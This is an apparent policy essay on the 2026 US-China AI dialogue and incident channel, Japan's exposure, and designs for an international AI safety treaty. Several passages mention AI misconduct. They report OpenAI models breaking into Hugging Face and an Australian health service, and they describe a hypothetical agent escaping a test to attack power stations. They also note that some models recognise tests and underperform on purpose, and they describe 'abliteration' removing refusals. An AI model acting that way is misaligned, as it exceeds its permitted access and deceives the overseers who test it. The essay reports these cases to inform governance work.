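The United States and China could settle some AI safety issues between themselves, but so far they have agreed only to talk and to warn each other. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. By early December neither had publicly explained how the channel would work, and neither had accepted a limit on AI development. Other countries, including Japan, are not part of these talks.

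### From Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technology specialists from the White House and the State Department, while the diplomat in charge of relations with North America led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

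After the two presidents met in Lima on 16 November 2024, their governments did agree on one point, that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to agree on, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. The agreement did not cover software that might influence the decision, such as a system that interprets early-warning data. A year later, neither country supported the UN General Assembly's broader text on nuclear command systems.

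Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York and discussed mainly trade, but also AI (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), although the Geneva meeting came earlier.

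The officials who negotiate tariffs now also handle AI. They have better access to the two presidents than the Geneva delegations had, and they can more easily trade a concession on AI for one on something else. But a quarrel over tariffs is also more likely to interrupt the AI talks.

On 24 September, just before Xi's visit to Washington, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He said that was China's position too, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Justice Department. Two days earlier he had told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His reason, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), was that new guardrails might make the United States lose its lead. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez,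 2026) reports that Bessent had also said "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

Standing beside Trump at the White House, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The two countries reached a modest agreement by the end of the visit.

### One agreement, two versions

The White House published its account in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council released its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives the wording of both.

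| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese side kept writing "AI". Elsewhere, "super intelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, so the difference in terms could later lead the two sides to disagree about which incidents count.

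Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. Nobody has said publicly which incidents count, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent's description leaves many cases unclear. Two of the cases below happened in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face and when one of them entered a non-public part of an Australian health statistics service.

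| Incident | What the governments would have to decide |
|---|---|
| An American model breaks into an American company (Hugging Face) | Does it count if nobody in China is affected? |
| An American model enters another country's systems (Australia) | Who tells the country affected? |
| Criminals run a Chinese open model on their own computers and attack an American hospital | Must China report on a model it cannot monitor? |
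| AI on a naval drone misidentifies a ship | Does the alert go through the AI channel or a military one? |

The military case might belong in separate talks, because the two governments also agreed in Washington to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The channel would be most useful when an accident looks like an attack. If an AI agent escaped during a test at a Chinese company and began attacking American power stations, American analysts would see attacks coming from Chinese servers and might conclude that Beijing had ordered them. A message within the first hour, with instructions for blocking the agent, could prevent retaliation. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warned that one side could misread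 a technical event in this way without shared criteria for alerts and responses.

But a government that had attacked on purpose would have good reason to send the same message. To be believed, China would probably have to hand over logs or other evidence, which might expose how its model works. A rival would also learn from an alert what a model can do. Both governments would therefore be tempted to wait until they were certain, and by then the warning might be useless. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told EconoTimes that the two governments might start by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information.

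Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", a teleprinter link set up in 1963. A closer precedent is a US-Soviet agreement of September 1971, in which each side promised to report immediately any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. Negotiators could define that threshold fairly precisely because a possible nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas an AI accident may look like ordinary hacking or a software fault for days.

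### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. In October, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao referred the reporter to the department in charge, Beijing Daily reported. A week before the summit, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue. The Americans expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary had not listed either subject, according to EconoTimes.

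Accounts of what the leaders agreed differ. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more on AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese account does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or any agreement on military AI.

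Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it.

Bessent's version was the most specific. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These remarks describe different rules. The first would prohibit an army from letting a drone choose and strike a single target alone, which the second would allow.

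*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. American diplomats spent the same week in Geneva opposing a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Trump therefore probably did not intend to accept a new restriction on American forces.

The planned exchange took place only if the leaders' conversation counts. That conversation produced an oral understanding, and only the Americans have described its military part. By early December, there was no public sign that testing experts had held a working session. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

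### Beijing's answer about the UN

China insists that the UN should be the main channel for AI rules, so a private arrangement with Washington looks inconsistent. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesperson, whether the dialogue marked a shift towards the American model and whether it was enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). He called the bilateral talks a path towards AI that benefits everyone and part of a stable relationship between the two countries, but did not say whether they were enough.

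The United States and China could reasonably set up an incident channel between themselves. Two governments that might go to war over a misunderstanding need to reach each other quickly and privately, which they cannot do through a meeting of 193 states. China would find a bilateral approach harder to defend if the two countries began writing rules for everyone else, because Beijing has spent years criticising governance by "small circles".

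Some of China's partners are already wary. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg thinks this was aimed partly at American chip controls, but it would apply equally to a US-Chinese agreement that stopped other countries from training advanced models.

### The case for a two-power agreement first

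The main argument for starting with the United States and China is that they have about 90% of large-scale AI computing power, so limits on frontier AI would achieve little without them. The two governments would also only need to agree with each other, without having to satisfy dozens of others that could hold out for unrelated concessions.

Deals between leading powers preceded both the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Paris Agreement, which gives the argument some support. Some dangers are also mainly bilateral. If the United States mistakes a Chinese accident for an attack, a treaty with a hundred members will not help much unless the two governments can talk to each other.

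A limit that bound only two powers would not last indefinitely. Suppose the United States and China froze their computing power at 75% and 15% of today's total, while everyone else, starting from 10%, doubled theirs every year. Together the others would pass China in about seven months and the United States in about three years. They would need huge numbers of chips, and Washington and its allies could restrict the supply. But that would require help from Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands, so other governments would have to take part well before the three years were up.

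Like Taira's case for including China, the argument is also weaker for measures that are worthwhile even without an international agreement. South Korea, for example, required developers of very large models to take safety measures without waiting for the United States and China to agree.

Roytburg reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested to the Security Council that governments begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Trump and Xi have instead started with an alert system that covers only their two countries. This is politically easier because neither country has to give anything up, but it gives them no practice in checking whether the other keeps a promise.

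### Too weak, and easily interrupted

Critics can fairly say that the September agreement does nothing to slow a dangerous race. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. After Shenzhen, Bessent even argued that American companies' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He said competition would not affect the understanding on military AI.

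Supporters can answer that a broader deal was not available. Just before the Washington summit, Campbell (2026) argued in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Small steps can also lead to larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed on their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972. But nine years is a long time in AI, and the hotline did not cause the later agreement by itself.

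A harder problem is that the channel might stop working just when it was needed. China has repeatedly suspended talks with the United States during disputes:

| Date | Dispute | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | The speaker of the US House visited Taiwan | Cancelled several military talks and suspended climate talks |
| February 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | Its defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary |
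| July 2024 | The United States sold weapons to Taiwan | Suspended talks on nuclear arms control |

The refused call is the most worrying precedent, because an incident channel is of little use if nobody answers it in a crisis. The United States can also end cooperation. The Trump administration has abandoned earlier international commitments, and a later president could drop an informal understanding with China just as easily.

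Relations were friendly but insecure after Shenzhen. New American chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington threatened them, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Bessent said Trump and Xi's relationship now defined the one between their countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He meant this as praise for their frequent meetings, but Trump is due to leave office in January 2029.

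The talks have survived some strain. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but Xi still met Trump. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make this stability more durable. The AI channel would probably be safer if technical staff ran it and exchanged routine messages every week. A government could still cut off that contact, but it would gain less publicity by doing so than by cancelling a meeting of ministers.

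### What Japan stands to lose

Japan's government does not appear to have published a detailed response to the September agreement or to Bessent's account of Shenzhen, though Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi and South Korea's president discussed the coming US-China talks when they met two days before the summit. Tokyo has good reason to be cautious, because welcoming the deal would mean endorsing terms that nobody has defined, while criticising it would offend the United States, which protects Japan.

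The most immediate risk for Japan is that it would be warned too late. If an escaped Chinese or American model also threatened Japanese hospitals or banks, the September agreement would not require either government to warn Japan. The United States might pass on a warning from China, but American officials in a crisis could be reluctant to share what China had told them in confidence.

American chip controls are another concern. According to Roytburg, loosening them was one of Xi's main requests in Washington. If Trump did so in return for a safety agreement, Japan would have taken risks with its own export controls to support a policy that the United States then weakened.

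Taiwan matters even more to Japan, and Trump and Xi discussed it at the same meeting as AI. Xinhua reported that Trump said the United States did not support Taiwan's independence. There is no evidence that the two leaders linked Taiwan to AI, but Japan has no way to prevent them from doing so.

Japanese officials remember well being left out when the United States opened talks with China. In July 1971 Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, secretly visited Beijing, and on 15 July President Richard Nixon announced that he would go too. Japan had supported the American policy of not recognising the People's Republic, yet Prime Minister Eisaku Sato learned of the change only minutes before the broadcast. His successor, Kakuei Tanaka, went to Beijing in September 1972 and established diplomatic relations, more than six years before the United States did.

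The comparison is imperfect because Nixon's opening was secret, whereas Trump and Xi announced their dialogue publicly. But Japan has fewer ways to respond this time. Tanaka could reduce Japan's exposure by making his own arrangement with China, but Takaichi cannot easily do that while Beijing demands that she retract her remarks on Taiwan.

A more encouraging precedent comes from the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over medium-range nuclear missiles. Some proposals would have removed the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe but left others in Asia, within range of Japan. Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone objected, and at the 1983 G7 summit in Williamsburg he helped secure a statement that the members' security was indivisible and global. The 1987 treaty eliminated the missiles in Asia too. Japan was not solely responsible, since the Soviet Union had its own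 reasons to accept this and China had also complained about the missiles. Still, Japan influenced a treaty between two other powers by getting its interests into the American position early.

Japan could try the same approach with AI. It could ask Washington to promise to relay any alert that affects an ally, and seek support for this in the G7. The G7 had already begun discussing the security of frontier AI in October. Japan could also offer the questions that companies answer under the Hiroshima process as a starting point for describing incidents. China did not help write them and might object to the name, but the questions are fairly neutral.

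Japan has less power to withhold anything. If a deal depended on selling China more chipmaking equipment, Tokyo could refuse to relax its export licences, but its manufacturers would probably want the sales, and defying Washington would be risky. Japan would have more leverage over an agreement to keep advanced chips from countries that had not joined, since those countries might otherwise build their own chip factories with Japanese machines and materials.

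Japan's best protection may be the reporting duty its government is already drafting, which would also cover foreign companies. American developers would then report some serious accidents directly to Japan, whether or not the US government shared what it knew. Japan would learn much less about Chinese models that people there had downloaded.

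## What kind of AI safety treaty could both blocs accept?

China and Japan could probably both accept a treaty under which governments share reports of serious AI incidents and test models with the same methods. They might also accept a ban on a few extreme uses. A limit on the computing power used in training is much less likely, because neither government has proposed one and inspectors could not yet check it reliably.

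Researchers and governments put forward four main designs in 2025 and 2026, and a treaty could combine them.

| Design | What a state would have to do | How others would check | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and shared tests | Make developers report incidents and test by common methods | Repeat tests, whistleblowers, reports from victims | Has proposed a worldwide testing standard | Is drafting similar duties at home |
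| Ban on a few uses or capabilities | Outlaw what is on the list | Tests before release, intelligence | Open to narrow bans | Has drafted rules on several of the same dangers |
| Limit on training | Declare chips and stop large training runs | Chip counts, inspections, training records | Has proposed no limit | Has stated no position |
| Inspection agency | Declare facilities and admit inspectors | The agency's own staff | Open to oversight within the UN | Cautious |

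### What 22 leaders asked for in September

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for tighter control of the most capable AI models. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney to ask for support, and Carney agreed within ten minutes, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026).

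*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, contains three requests. Companies should test models before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

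The leaders called for "mandatory" testing but did not specify who would require it. Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting but not necessarily to a halt. The appeal is not binding and sets no limit on training.

It had 22 signatories from 20 countries, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

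This list includes countries from across the usual camps. Kazakhstan helped found China's WAICO, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS, and Australia and Singapore later signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration. But Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries on the list.

The United States and China did not sign the appeal, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) pointed out. Neither seems to have publicly refused, though Trump told the UN a day later that he rejected any global scheme to control AI. China's absence is harder to explain, because the appeal gives the UN a central role and warns against widening the gap between countries. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. Beijing may have disliked the proposal for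 independent evaluators or seen the appeal as a Western project.

Japan did not sign at the launch either. Other leaders could still endorse the appeal afterwards, but there is no sign that Japan did.

### Incident reports and shared tests

Japan does appear to have signed a similar text seven weeks later. On 9 November France hosted a meeting that produced a declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The list remained open to new endorsements, and a day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

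The German-language news site Sumikai reported that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had not signed (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*). That report matches only the first list, so Japan most likely joined after Canada published that list. Neither list includes the United States or China.

The Paris declaration comes closest to a draft of the first design. Its signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. They also want to classify incidents the same way and warn one another quickly. Developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training or internal use.

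Companies signed as well as governments. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are on both lists, although the US government is on neither. Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers are missing.

According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration is too weak. The criticism is fair, because signatories promise strict compliance only with safety standards that their own national authorities have set or recognised, so a country with weak standards would have little to change. They also made no commitment to create a new body for sharing reports, agreeing only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

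A treaty could turn these promises into duties. Each state would require its developers to report serious incidents and would pass the reports on. The US-China incident channel could carry some of these reports, but only between those two governments.

Governments would have several ways to check each other. Victims often notice an attack before anyone reports it, employees may come forward, and two institutes can test the same model and compare results. Testing a model that anyone can download requires no permission, so Japan can already test most leading Chinese models, but it needs a company's cooperation to examine a closed American model as thoroughly.

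A network of government institutes already tests AI models jointly. Japan and the United States were among its ten founding members in 2024, but China was not. In one exercise, members tested two open models in ten languages, including Japanese and Mandarin. China set up its own counterpart to these institutes in 2025, so a treaty could connect the two sides without creating new laboratories.

Rivals would still have to choose carefully what to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose secrets or give a rival a chance to do harm. It finds research on verification and shared protocols more suitable than some other subjects. For example, two governments testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon can agree on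 how many experts should question it and how to score the answers. But if they also exchange the questions and the best answers, each may learn something about making a weapon.

Countries without their own testing institutes would gain most from this design. Developers with frequent incidents would lose some reputation, and so might honest developers that look hard for problems, because they will have more to report. Developers of open models would face a different difficulty, because they cannot see what users do with their copies. Signatories in Paris acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Chinese standards officials have described a similar problem, and neither group has proposed ending open release.

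Both governments already want parts of this design, but they would probably disagree about who runs the tests and whether reports go to the UN, a network of institutes or WAICO.

### A ban on a few uses or capabilities

In September 2025 a group of scientists, former officials and others urged governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They offered examples but left the final list to governments. An agreement should rest on clear prohibitions, verification that others can audit and an independent body to oversee it, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*. With less than a month left, governments will almost certainly miss the deadline.

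A treaty could ban particular uses of AI, such as letting it launch a nuclear weapon, or ban developers from building models with particular capabilities, such as the ability to copy themselves to other computers and resist shutdown.

Bans on military uses are easy to sign but very hard to check, because no government will let a rival inspect its nuclear command system. Developers can test a model for banned capabilities before release, but only after training at least part of it. Some models also recognise tests and deliberately do badly, so a test that finds no banned capability does not prove the model is safe. A government that trained a dangerous model in secret would not submit it for testing.

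Biological weapons are the most promising subject for a treaty. China, Japan and the United States all belong to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspectors. In September 2025 Trump told the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce it with the help of an AI verification system. A new agreement could require developers to test whether a model gives serious help with such weapons, and to withhold any model that does. Japan's draft rules already target this danger.

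A treaty could also cover loss of human control over AI. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, prominent Chinese and Western scientists endorsed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers. The scientists were not speaking for their governments, but Chinese officials have since described several of the same dangers.

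The talks on autonomous weapons show how governments might write such a ban too narrowly. China's five conditions for a banned weapon exclude nearly every weapon an army would want. Negotiators could make an AI ban just as narrow by covering only models that escape "completely" or improve themselves "without any" human involvement. Adding more prohibitions would make agreement harder, because China would almost certainly reject a ban on mass surveillance and the United States resists new limits on its armed forces.

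### A limit on training

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop training runs above 10²⁴ operations. States would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared facility.

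This is a drastic limit, since outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 20 times as much to train GPT-4 in 2022. South Korea's safety duties, by contrast, start at 10²⁶ operations. A simple formula gives the number of chips that each level requires:

chips needed = total operations ÷ (speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × training time in seconds)

An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically achieve around 40% of that. A training run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days therefore needs about 29,000 chips, and a run of 10²⁴ operations in the same time needs about 290. Sixteen chips would take about five years to complete the smaller run, which makes the proposed exemption for small groups of chips fairly safe. Newer chips are faster, so the same runs need fewer of them.

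Who gains from a limit on computing power depends on how governments set it. Under an equal ceiling, the United States would give up its lead and China could catch up. If both countries froze their computing power at present levels, China would stay far behind. Washington would therefore prefer the freeze, and Beijing would prefer the ceiling. Japan would lose less than the United States or China under either version.

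Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, after two years a developer could do with 10²⁶ operations what once took 8 × 10²⁶. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research too, but compliance would be even harder to verify because the research can be done on a whiteboard.

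### Checking the limit, step by step

Inspectors would first have to count the chips. They could start with the production records of TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, and trace serial numbers to data centres. They would only need to see a random sample. If a country declares a million chips but has secretly moved 10,000 of them, inspectors who ask to see 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

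Sampling works only for declared chips, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip factories and some way to find smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s working together in one place, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks.

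The second step is to find and inspect data centres. With cooling and other equipment, 29,000 H100s use roughly 40 megawatts, enough to show up in satellite images and electricity records. The 290 chips for a smaller run use about 0.4 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary office building. So outsiders have a good chance of spotting a site that breaks the South Korean threshold, but not one that breaks only the much lower limit in the American proposal. Developers can also divide a run among several sites.

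Inspectors on site could count machines and examine the cables between them. Training a large model usually requires much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions does, so a treaty could limit the speed of these connections in data centres that are supposed only to serve users.

The third step is to check what the chips were used to train. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that software built into each chip should occasionally save evidence of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns. The developer would keep records of the data, code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors could choose part of the training run, repeat it and see whether the result matched what the chip had saved. A developer who had hidden a larger run would have to invent a consistent history for it.

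This method is elegant but not ready. Governments would need chips whose records a state could not falsify, even with years of physical access. Because of rounding differences, repeating an honestly reported computation may not give exactly the same result. Developers also now do much of their training by having a model generate many answers and reinforcing the good ones, which can look like ordinary use from the outside.

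Finally, inspectors could interview staff and protect whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several layers at once. But Baker and colleagues concluded that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

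| Step | What a rival could learn | What does not work yet |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Total computing power, possibly including military stocks | Finding undeclared chips |
| Inspecting data centres | Locations, layout and equipment, which would help a saboteur | Finding small sites and runs split among several |
| Checking what was trained | Data, methods and perhaps the model itself | Tamper-proof records, and telling training from ordinary use |
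| Interviewing staff | Who the key people are and where security is weak | Protecting whistleblowers from their own government |

The third step would expose the most. One remedy is to repeat the training in a sealed data centre that both sides have checked, and to reveal only whether the records match. Both governments would have to trust the equipment inside, which is hard when one of them, or its ally, made most of it.

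Inspections would also need to be far more frequent than the yearly visits of the nuclear model. Inspectors would have about three months to discover a 100-day training run, and less time if the developer used more chips.

China would likely resist the last two steps because it emphasizes sovereignty, and American companies would probably object just as strongly. Counting chips might be easier to accept. Japan could help because its companies supply factories in several countries, and their sales records would give a rough check on how many chips those factories can make.

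The two blocs could reasonably start with verification research. A joint project to build a tamper-proof monitoring device would not commit either side to a limit, and each would have a reason to look for flaws in the other's design.

### An agency like the IAEA

The institution in the September appeal would do some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does. Carney has proposed something related, which Zeff and colleagues describe as a global "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints. Members would declare their large data centres and developers, admit inspectors and pay for the staff.

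An agency's inspectors can only check compliance with rules that states have accepted, such as a treaty's testing requirements or limits on training. Without such a treaty, the agency could still help by gathering incident reports, training evaluators from poorer countries and developing inspection methods.

The IAEA's history shows the value and the limits of inspection. Its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site in the 1980s but missed the secret weapons work there, because their job was to check the material Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, governments wrote a new agreement that gave inspectors wider access. The agency cannot punish violations itself, but it can refer them to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. An AI agency with the same procedure would have no way to penalise the two countries that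 matter most.

China could find the idea attractive if the agency belonged to the UN and shared technology with developing countries, as the IAEA does. In 2023, Beijing called for discussion of an international AI institution. The United States would lose the most freedom and is the least likely to join while Trump is president.

Japan has unusual experience with international inspection. Its civilian nuclear industry has been open to IAEA inspectors for decades, and a Japanese diplomat, Yukiya Amano, led the agency from 2009 to 2019. Taira, the former digital minister, wants AI governance modelled on nuclear governance. Takaichi has been less specific. At the Paris meeting she called international cooperation essential and wanted governments to encourage innovation while managing risks, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She also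 said that Japan aims to host an AI summit soon, which would be a natural place to clarify its position.

### Starting with middle powers

Countries other than the United States and China could write a treaty first and make it worth joining. The September appeal and the Paris declaration are early steps toward a coalition of these countries. Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November to cooperate more closely on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

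Members could share testing staff, incident warnings and computing power, and restrict trade with outsiders. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed that an international body certify whether each country regulates AI properly. Members would stop importing products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and stop selling those countries specialised chips and other inputs they need. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) also suggested using trade restrictions to press holdouts to join. The ozone treaty similarly combined help for members with a trade ban on non-members.

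The coalition's members would have much more to lose than their targets. The members have little of the world's AI computing power, so their own restraint would barely reduce the danger. Most of them use American models, and several rely on American protection. Washington could respond to a trade restriction by imposing tariffs or cutting off chips, and Japan would be especially exposed.

Supporters can reply that the coalition could be useful without stopping training. American companies want to sell in Europe, Canada and Japan, and a test would cost them little compared with losing those markets. Some already promised in Paris to support independent evaluation where appropriate. The Netherlands, which signed both texts, and Japan could also withhold chipmaking equipment, though it is hard to imagine them doing this to the United States because their equipment makers depend on American parts.

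The coalition could therefore probably establish common tests and incident reporting, but it could not impose a cap on training. It would also have to invite China early. If middle powers finished the rules and then threatened to exclude Chinese models, Beijing could call the coalition another "small circle", and many developing countries would agree.

Britain hopes to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). China, Japan and the United States would all consider them there, but the G20 works by consensus, so any of the three could weaken the text.

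### Waiting for the AI powers

A treaty could instead take effect only once certain named countries have joined. The list would have to include the United States and China, and perhaps other countries with advanced AI developers or chip factories. Either rival could then ratify without fear of being bound while the other was not.

A clause requiring every state to join was not credible in the ten-state example, but one requiring only the United States and China to join would be much more credible. Neither would limit its own frontier models while the other refused, so neither could expect the treaty to take effect without its own participation.

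The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows the risk of making a treaty depend on ratification by named states. It opened for signature in 1996 and requires 44 of them to ratify. Japan did so in 1997. The United States and China signed but never ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, and a delay that long would make an AI treaty useless. Naming the states gives each of them a veto, and the longer the list, the more likely it is that one will use its veto or demand something in return for ratifying.

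But the test ban has had some success. Governments built a worldwide network of monitoring stations without waiting for the treaty to take effect, and the network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. By late 2025, only India, Pakistan and North Korea had openly tested a nuclear weapon since the treaty opened, though other pressures also contributed to that restraint. Governments could not expect AI monitoring to work as well, because a secret training run produces no shock wave.

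Negotiators could avoid some of the delay by making only part of the treaty depend on ratification by the United States and China. Duties to test models and report incidents are worthwhile even without those two countries, so they could start as soon as a modest number of others joined. A limit on training would wait until both had ratified the treaty and agreed that they could verify the limit. No other country's ratification should be required, since each one added would give another country a veto without covering much more computing power.

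Japan could join the first part without changing its draft law much, and the second part would address its long-standing complaint that competitors face lighter rules. China could join the first part while denying that it had accepted a cap. But governments might ratify the easy duties, declare success and never put the limit into effect. A fixed date for reviewing the verification technology would make that somewhat harder, especially if the treaty required both powers to report publicly on what they had tried.
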